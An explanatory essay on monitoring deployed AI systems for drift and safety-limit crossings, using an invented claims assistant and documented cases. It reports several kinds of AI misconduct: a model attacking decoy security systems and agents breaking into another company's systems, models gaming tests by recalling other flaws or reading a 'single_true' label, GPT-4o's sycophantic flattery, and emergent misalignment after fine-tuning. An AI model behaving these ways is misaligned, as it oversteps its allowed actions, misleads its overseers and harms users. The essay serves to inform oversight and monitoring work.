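# Detecting when a deployed AI system drifts outside its safety limits, and deciding when to flag it

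## Background: approval, monitoring and the people responsible

Before an AI system goes into use, its developer tests it, and sometimes an outside body checks the results. An approval is the decision, based on this evidence, to let the system operate for a stated purpose and within stated limits. The evidence dates from testing, but the system then runs for months or years. During that time, suppliers replace the underlying model, engineers rewrite the system's instructions, users make requests that no tester thought of, and other software around the system changes. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring the system during this period to learn whether it still behaves as it did at approval.

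A *safety limit* is a stated bound on what an approved system may do, how often it may fail, or where people may use it. A *baseline* is the recorded behaviour with which later behaviour is compared. *Drift* is a lasting, unplanned change in the system's behaviour from its approved baseline. A system can drift for a year without breaking any limit, and a single bad action can break a limit even if the system has not drifted.

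### What an approval covers

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. In its FAQ on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission explains that a model does not count as an AI system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission also classes most agents as AI systems. An agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools and reacting to the results, and it typically contains a general-purpose model behind an interface.

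This example uses an invented insurance-claims assistant, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. Policyholders write to it after a burst pipe or a car accident, and it gives 2,000 answers a day. A software firm built it on a model that the firm rents from an AI company. The assistant also has standing instructions (such as "never promise a payment"), tools that search the policy documents and open a claim, and a memory of earlier conversations with the same customer. It is intended for household and motor claims from one insurer's customers.

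An approval of this assistant covers all of these parts together, because a change to any of them can change the assistant's answers. If the insurer starts using the assistant for life insurance, the approval no longer matches how it is used, even though the software is unchanged. Similarly, the EU's legal definition of "intended purpose", given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes the specific context and conditions of use.

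Published safety evidence often covers the model but not the agent built on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined thirty widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only four had their own system card, a developer's account of tests and risks. For twenty-five of the agents, developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests. The index draws on public information and letters from developers, so private tests may well exist. The gap matters because, according to Staufer and colleagues, safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model's abilities.

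A certificate can guard against this confusion if it lists the conditions it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate specify the model version, the safety configuration, how users access the system, and which changes should prompt a new review. It warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The claims assistant's approval sets a safety limit of 0.5% harmful answers, such as telling a customer that a covered loss is not covered. Testing at approval measured a rate of 0.4%, which serves as the baseline. At 2,000 answers a day, the limit is ten harmful answers and the baseline is eight, which leaves a margin of two.

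### Who is involved, and what each can see

Four parties share responsibility for a running system. The developer builds it, and the deployer (here, the insurer) puts it to use. A certifier is an outside body that verifies the system against stated requirements; several US bills call it an independent verification organization. A regulator enforces the law.

No single party holds all the information that monitoring draws on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts this information into data about how customers integrate and use a model, data about usage inside a particular application, and data about impacts and incidents. In the insurance case, the AI company would hold much of the integration data and the insurer would hold the conversations. Evidence of harm would be spread across complaints, claims files and the regulator's mail.

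**The developer** knows how it built the system and which version is running. How much it can see of the system's use depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues contrast OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with HubSpot's Breeze. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it, and can see the setting in which the agent is used. Breeze is a platform on which businesses assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will run those agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

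**The deployer** is closest to the people affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the places where a model's operator can monitor it: the hardware, user interactions, inputs and outputs, internal computations, and the chain of thought, which is the working text the model writes before its answer. An insurer that rents its assistant would usually have access to the conversations but little else.

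The AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes many uses in employment and law enforcement. These duties have yet to take effect. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers will have to monitor operation according to the provider's instructions and keep automatic logs for at least six months. This covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it excludes whatever a supplier records on its own servers. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they will have to tell the provider and the authority and suspend use.

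**The certifier** can see only what its contract allows. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in whether the certifier could notice a change after its initial examination. The readiness dates are estimates they made in January 2026, and the last two assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | What the certifier can see | Ability to notice later change | Readiness |
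|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an ordinary software connection, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Little; conclusions age quickly | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the system's internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Can check that the deployed model is the one examined | Early to mid-2026 |
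| 3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs, internal safety communications | Automated detection of drift and undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Designed to work even against deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

At the lowest level, the certifier takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even this might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Their scheme covers only companies that develop the most capable models. They argue that a check on a business further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model, so the certifier of the claims assistant would depend on another auditor's work at the AI company.

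**The regulator** is usually the party furthest from the system's day-to-day operation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market. Providers must update their risk assessments and technical documents afterwards, but they can generally do this through periodic reports, which may reveal little about how an agent is behaving. Regulators depend heavily on the other parties to notice and report particular failures.

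### From alarm to report

Because the first party to notice something is often not the one that must act on it, it helps to keep four steps apart.

1. An **alarm** is a signal from a statistical test or a rule that behaviour may have changed or a limit may have been crossed.
2. A **flag** is an alarm that someone passes to a person or body that must decide what to do about it.
3. A **crossing** is the judgement, after examination of a flag, that the system went outside a safety limit.
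4. A **report** goes to an authority when the event is a *reportable incident*, one that a law or agreement obliges someone to report within a set time.

At a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine that keeps bacteria out of the supply. One night the reading falls below a set level, and the control software raises an alarm. The alarm becomes a flag when the software calls the duty engineer, who must decide what to do. She takes samples, and the laboratory finds *E. coli* in water for which the rules allow none. That finding is the basis for judging that a crossing took place. The utility then files a report with the health authority, as the law requires.

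A week later the same sensor gives another low reading because an air bubble has passed it. The software takes a second reading, which is normal, and logs both. The alarm stops at this first step, so nobody gets a call.

The sensor measured chlorine, but the limit was on bacteria. Monitors of AI systems are often indirect in the same way, because what matters is slow or expensive to measure. Not every flag leads to a report. If the samples had been clean, the engineer would have closed the flag without finding a crossing, and some crossings do not have to be reported. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that the water is within the limit, because bacteria can enter the supply without changing the chlorine reading.

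An alarm should not count as a crossing, as the claims assistant illustrates. Suppose reviewers check every answer and a simple rule raises an alarm on any day with more than ten harmful ones. If the true rate stays at 0.4% and errors occur independently, chance alone will trigger the alarm on about 18% of days. The insurer would get about 67 alarms a year from a system that had not changed. Sending every alarm straight to the regulator would soon make the reports worthless, and the monitor would also become worthless if staff learned to ignore its alarms. Statistical tests can reduce false alarms, but they usually take longer to detect a real change.

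### What practitioners find hard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, drew 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a wider consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

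The result describes what practitioners find difficult and divides monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. It does not measure how often monitoring fails, and it leaves out research after mid-2025. The right-hand column applies the categories to the invented claims assistant.

| Category | NIST's question | For the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Is the share of harmful answers still near 0.4%? |
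| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do answers still arrive when the policy search is slow? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do customers understand what an answer commits the insurer to? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can one customer trick it into showing another's file? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it follow insurance and privacy law? |
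| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do more people with valid claims give up? |

Rao and colleagues call a problem a "gap" if it has had too little attention and a "barrier" if it is a known obstacle to good monitoring. They admit that the two overlap. For example, the full document lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier, but NIST's web summary, *New Report*, lists it as a gap.

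Detecting drift is one of the barriers. Workshop participants asked how anyone can tell that a model has become outdated. This is difficult partly because the correct answers needed to check a model in live use often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. The insurer might learn that an answer was wrong only weeks later, when a customer disputes a rejected claim.

Logs split among companies are another barrier. If the claims assistant gives a harmful answer because its search tool returned an outdated policy, the insurer may have logged the answer, the software firm the search, and the AI company the model version. Someone has to combine the three logs to find the cause. This is harder with many interacting agents, because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same instant.

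Rao and colleagues identify information sharing, including about incidents, as a gap. According to the literature they reviewed, there is no central body to receive reports, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. Participants did not know where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to publicise their failures, and activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot lawfully share without consent. As a result, a second insurer using the same assistant could run into a fault that the first had found months earlier.

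Even with a good detector, someone has to decide what to do with its output. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they called for "deviation thresholds", set in advance, that would trigger a review or a correction.

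## What a safety limit is

The claims assistant's limit of 0.5% harmful answers doesn't specify who decides that an answer is harmful or over what period the insurer counts. The period affects how often an unchanged assistant exceeds the limit by chance. In a thirty-day month the assistant gives 60,000 answers, so the limit is 300 harmful answers and the expected number is 240. An unchanged assistant would exceed 300 in fewer than one month in 5,000, compared with 18% of days under the daily count.

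Limits also differ in what they bound, and this determines what evidence can show a crossing.

| Limit on | Example for the claims assistant | Observation that shows a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | At most 0.5% of answers in a month are harmful | A count too high for chance to explain |
| Actions | Never promise a payment | One logged promise |
| Conditions of use | Household and motor claims only | One answer about life insurance |
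| Capabilities | Cannot write working computer attacks | One working attack in a test |

### Outcomes

An outcome limit caps how often harmful results occur. If it applies to the underlying rate, 301 harmful answers in a month do not prove that the assistant has crossed it, because an assistant running at exactly 0.5% would exceed 300 about half the time. The count would have to reach about 330 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A cautious certifier could instead ask the insurer to show that the rate is below 0.5%, which would take a count of about 270 or fewer. For counts between 270 and 330, the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

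Failure rates from safety tests are a poor substitute for this count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable broadly released model, reports scores on conversations that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A model that fails 5% of the time on such a test could fail only 0.1% of the time with ordinary customers.

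### Actions

An action limit restricts what an agent may access or do, whatever the result. The assistant crosses its limit if it promises payment once, even if the insurer would have paid anyway. An agent's *authorization boundary* is the combination of data, tools, task scope and duration permitted for a given request.

A breach is easy to recognise afterwards from a complete log. Predicting one is harder, because a tester has to give the agent both an opportunity and a reason to break the rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a test, based on ExploitGym, a hacking test during which OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into another company's systems. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoys, so that an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys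 in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even 100 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

### Conditions of use

In automated driving, the limits on where and when a system may operate are called its *operational design domain*. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) defines this as the specific static and dynamic conditions within which an automated driving system is designed to function. For a driverless shuttle, the static conditions might include the streets of one district, and the dynamic ones might include daylight and no more than light rain. The standard gives developers a hierarchy of headings for listing these conditions.

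*Road vehicles*, a standard from the British standards body BSI, applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, according to its scope statement. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked, and at level 4 nobody needs to take over while the car is within its domain. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so it would have no domain limit to cross.

The shuttle can cross a limit without driving badly, so the evidence for a crossing is a reading of the conditions, such as the shuttle's position or the rainfall. Someone must take that reading, but ISO's *Road Vehicles* does not cover monitoring of the conditions, according to a pre-publication page for the standard. A developer could therefore write "light rain" in the correct format and still have no sensor that detects heavy rain. The insurer has the same problem if nobody sorts customers' questions by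 type of insurance.

### Capabilities

A capability limit concerns what a system can do, whether or not it has done it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Reaching a threshold does not automatically ban the model.

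A model that repeatedly fails a task might still succeed later with better instructions or tools, so OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. An unchanged model can also become more capable after approval if engineers give it new tools. The framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers train the model further, makes the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable.

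### Why monitors use proxies

A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about, like the chlorine reading at the waterworks. Some outcomes are too rare or too dangerous to measure directly, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, so people use proxies for them.

As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the state's attorney general license certifiers to verify that AI systems keep particular risks at an acceptable level. For each risk, a license applicant would have to define that level and propose measurable outcome metrics that are "reasonable proxies" for reaching it. The applicant would also have to supply baselines, targets, data sources and measurement methods, and explain how it would keep checking the systems it had verified.

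The bill concerns personal injury and property damage. A certifier of the claims assistant might fill in the required items like this:

| Required item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Water damage spreads because a customer wrongly believes the policy does not cover repairs |
| Acceptable level | Wrong advice causes no measurable rise in damage among the insurer's customers |
| Outcome metric | Share of harmful answers |
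| Baseline and target | 0.4% at approval; below 0.5% each month |
| Data source | The insurer's stored conversations |
| Measurement method | Two claims experts check each answer separately against the policy |

A monitor could apply this plan every month, but it would be counting bad answers, and the risk is damage to houses. Some customers will ignore a wrong answer, while others will misread a correct one and leave the leak alone. The bill requires every part of the plan to be adequate before a certifier gets a licence, so the attorney general would have to decide whether the number of bad answers is a close enough proxy for the damage.

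Proxies can also fail for technical reasons, as OpenAI found with Astra. In a test called ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

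In a protein test, the model had to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired this test, along with older hacking tests that had become too easy to show differences between strong models.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

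The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable AI models, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

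On the simplest reading, a model is acceptable if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the value of its benefits, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. Suppose the benefits are worth $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Then the model is acceptable only if the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe.

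Whether a model is acceptable can also change while the model stays the same. If a cheaper rival halves the model's benefits to $1 billion, the highest acceptable probability falls to 0.1%, and a model with a risk of 0.15% would become unacceptable.

A monitor could not test this definition directly, but it could supply some of the evidence. An unsupervised cyberattack, for example, would be a reason to raise the estimate of *p*. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires would-be certifiers to propose benchmarks, metrics and methods, so any measurement would again rely on proxies. The Ohio approach is easier to monitor, but a certifier could propose a target that is easy to measure and too lax. The federal definition at least requires someone to ask whether the risk is worth taking.

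### Astra: a limit applied under doubt

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity before it knew whether Astra had reached it. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

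The framework gives no number for "many". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the Critical threshold extremely high and the High threshold vague.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI acted because it lacked evidence that Astra was below that level, rather than waiting for proof that Astra had reached it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Its framework already called for work on safeguards to start when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

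OpenAI applied the same default to individual flags, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff get an urgent alert if the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

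On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found two unknown flaws during the test built from recent ones. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI still had to judge whether these examples extended to "many" critical systems, and according to the framework, such decisions reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided when its own model had reached it, although the outside firm Irregular did some of the testing.

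According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might wrongly flag and stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The alternative in August was to continue testing with weaker controls on a model that might be able to attack well-protected systems. That could have been a much worse mistake, so it was reasonable to treat the limit as crossed.

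The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards of a matching standard. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its controls and judged them sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the declaration. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a second Critical model to a small group of vetted customers in November.

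### Three hard cases

**A system can do harm without breaking any written rule.** Suppose the claims assistant still gives eight harmful answers a day, or 0.4%, but six of them go to the 100 customers a day who write in Portuguese. Those customers get harmful answers 6% of the time, and everyone else about 0.1%. The assistant has not crossed its limit, because a limit has to be stated and nobody set one for each language.

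This verdict shows what needs repair, which here includes the limit as well as the assistant. Calling every harm a crossing would hide that. The verdict may seem to reward developers who write narrow limits, an incentive the Ohio General Assembly's bill deals with separately. Under the bill, a certifier could lose its licence if a system it verified caused material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, even if every metric looked good. That would give certifiers a reason to choose proxies close to the real harm.

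**A system works outside its approved conditions without harm.** The shuttle, approved for light rain, makes 50 trips in snow and nothing goes wrong, but it has still crossed its limit on every trip. The approval was based on tests in other weather, and 50 safe trips are compatible with an accident rate of almost 6% per trip. The developer can use the trips as evidence when asking for a wider approval, but they do not change the existing approval.

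Such cases are predictable. A vocabulary published by BSI (2023) uses a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the real conditions a vehicle may meet, and notes that some of them may lie outside the operational design domain. Comparing the two domains before launch would show that a shuttle designed for no worse than light rain is going to a city with snowy winters.

**A system can drift steadily towards its limit without crossing it.** Suppose the assistant's true rate of harmful answers starts at 0.40% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a month. After three months it is 0.46%, which is still inside the 0.5% limit, but it will reach the limit in another two months if the rise continues at that pace.

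The distance between the current value and the limit is the *safety margin*. It started at 0.10 points and is now 0.04. The margin has to cover the error in the measurement and any further change while people investigate and make repairs. This gives the level at which they should act:

action level = limit − (measurement error + monthly change × months needed to respond)

With 60,000 answers a month, chance can easily make the measured rate 0.05 points lower than the true one. If a repair takes six weeks, the true rate rises by 0.03 points in the meantime. The insurer should therefore act when the measured rate reaches 0.42%. But an unchanged assistant with a true rate of 0.40% would reach that level by chance in about one month in five. The original margin was too small, so the insurer needs a better assistant, faster repairs or a good reason to raise the limit.

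Margins on capability limits are harder to interpret. The OpenAI system card gives scores on three biological tests that serve as proxies for Critical capability, with higher scores meaning greater ability. OpenAI treats the thresholds as provisional.

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.60 |
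| How mutations affect a human protein, SHP2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

On the SHP2 test, Astra closed a third of the gap between Sol's score and the threshold. Two more gains of that size would reach the threshold, while scores on the other tests have barely changed. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set those for the SHP2 and coronavirus tests, and it says setting them is difficult.

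Capability can also jump from one model to the next, with no series of monthly readings to give warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Before then, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, because it expected the recent rise in scores to continue. The margin in this case is preparation time, since the safeguards for the next level have to be ready before the next model is.

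## What counts as drift, and what only looks like it

Drift is a lasting, unplanned change from the approved baseline. "Lasting" means that the change keeps appearing when someone repeats the measurement, though it need not affect every answer. The baseline is the system as approved, because comparing each week only with the week before can miss a slow decline. "Unplanned" refers to the behaviour, so a carefully planned update can still cause drift if it changes the system's behaviour in ways the engineers did not expect.

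An outside certifier can't see what the engineers intended, but can ask for a document written before the release, such as a release note or test plan, in which they predicted the change. If the developer has none, the certifier has good reason to treat the change as drift.

Drift can be harmless or even welcome. Suppose the claims assistant starts explaining policy terms in shorter sentences, though nobody planned the change, and its rate of harmful answers stays at 0.4%. This is drift, but its only downside is that the approval evidence now describes the system slightly less accurately.

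### Telling drift from its neighbours

Several events besides drift can change a monitor's readings in the same way. Each leaves evidence that someone with the right records can look for.

| What happened | Example for the claims assistant | Observable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | It begins to guess at policy terms instead of looking them up | The same test questions keep getting different answers, and no release plan predicted this |
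| Chance variation | One bad week | The gap is no larger than the gap between two runs of the same version |
| Planned update | The software firm makes it more cautious about flood claims | The change starts at a logged release whose plan predicted it |
| Misuse by a user | A customer finds a wording that extracts a promise of payment | The same wording also works on a stored copy of the approved version |
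| Change in people or inputs | More customers ask about cars | The mix of requests changes, but the failure rate for each kind of request does not |
| Change in the measuring tool | New reviewers apply a stricter standard | Old, stored answers get new scores |

Running the same version of a system twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Between the two versions, 27% of its opinions changed. When they ran each version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June. Chance could explain only a small part of the 27%.

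A change in inputs can push a system over a limit without any drift. Suppose the claims assistant gives harmful answers to 0.3% of household questions and 0.8% of motor questions. When 80% of questions are about household claims, the overall rate is the approved 0.4%. If the insurer then sells many more motor policies and the split becomes even, the rate rises to 0.55%, above the 0.5% limit. The assistant still treats each question as it did at approval, so retraining would have no change to undo. The insurer has to make it better at motor claims or restrict its use.

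A cluster of bad answers in a few accounts is not enough to identify misuse, since a technical fault can also affect some users far more than others. Replaying the suspicious requests on the approved version would settle whether the cause is misuse, but a deployer that rents its model may be unable to do so once the supplier has withdrawn that version.

### Where drift comes from

**Updates under an unchanged name.** An AI company can replace a model without changing its name. The software firm that built the claims assistant would then see different answers, with no change in its own logs to explain them. The firm can avoid this by using a fixed, dated version for as long as the AI company keeps it running.

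**Fine-tuning** is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. Its effects can spread well beyond that task. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues found this when they trained models to write computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that these models then gave toxic answers to general questions, and that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not have this effect.

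The rate of misaligned answers can be low. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment in which Dickson trained nine openly available models on insecure code. They gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the same models without that training. That tenfold increase adds only about six misaligned answers per thousand, which a short test could easily miss. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

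Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards. When Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on correct medical advice, one model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The other's fell by 31 points with step-by-step reasoning off. With reasoning on, it fell by 9 points, which is within the noise. These sizes are rough because the test had only 35 harmful requests and Kaplan had not planned the comparisons in advance. Still, an insurer that trains an assistant on its own policy documents has reason to test its refusals again afterward.

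**Settings and serving infrastructure.** The same trained model can behave differently if engineers change its instructions, the amount of reasoning it does before answering, or the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, the company's programming agent:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers in return for much shorter waits, and it explained the change to users in the product. This was a planned update, although users disliked it and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
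- On 26 March, a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour began deleting it at every later turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April. Nobody had planned this, so it was drift.
- On 16 April, engineers added an instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages. They wanted shorter messages, but the instruction also lowered coding quality, by 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. The brevity was planned and the loss of quality was drift.

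The last change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time.

**Accumulated memory.** An agent that stores earlier conversations or retrieves documents receives different text each month, even if nobody changes its software. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes systems that lose or misdirect information between steps while every component reports success. The claims assistant might omit a customer's change of address from a summary of her history, then choose the wrong policy and apply it correctly. An agent can similarly lose its rules during a long session.

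Hafez and colleagues propose measuring how much each message helps predict its reply. In their tests, swapping a message for another from the same conversation reduced this measure by about 90%. But none of their logs contained a known fault, and they don't claim to have a working detector.

Evidence that memory changes a system's general conduct is thinner than the evidence for the other causes. Kaplan placed 100 earlier exchanges containing harmful medical advice in a model's prompt, written as though the model had given the advice itself. The model's tendency to seek extra resources or power stayed within one percentage point of its level when the exchanges contained correct advice. It gave no harmful medical answers, though it failed to finish answering more often. The test covered only one small model and one kind of material, so it cannot rule out a stronger effect over months of real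 use.

### GPT-4 in 2023: a change in behaviour or a loss of ability?

An early, widely reported claim of drift concerned GPT-4. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

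All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so the June version would have looked far better on the composite numbers. The critique concluded that the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

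When Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite. The objection therefore accounts for much of the original 95-point fall, but a 33-point drop remained. Their composites were also easier to recognise than those in the critique. They were drawn at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas the critique used only composites with no factor below 30, which excludes roughly 95% of the composites in the range.

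The rest of the drop came mostly from how the model responded to an instruction. The researchers had told it to think step by step. In March it wrote out its working, with an average answer of 638 characters; in June the average was about four characters, enough for a bare "yes" or "no". Without the instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. A second task, counting numbers with a certain property in a short interval, gave an even clearer result because no yes-or-no habit could affect it:

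| Counting task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The June version was slightly better at answering directly but had largely stopped working through the steps when asked. That is a real change in behaviour, and it supports the critique's main point that behaviour can change without a loss of underlying ability. The instruction would still have failed for a customer whose product relied on it.

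Whether the change did harm could also depend on how the model's answers were used. In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. A programmer reading the answers would have noticed an improvement, but a system that ran them automatically would have broken down.

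Other changes were probably welcome. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular trick for getting round its safeguards, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. If so, the drop was a planned update, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

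On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is called *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

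OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

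The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

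The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped make the model too agreeable. A flattering model would tend to do well on it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't come from user ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

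The sycophancy was an unintended effect of a deliberate update, so this was drift caused by a planned release. A certifier could have used the release log to decide when to check the system, but the update plan would not have helped it decide what to look for.

### The Claude infrastructure faults of August 2025

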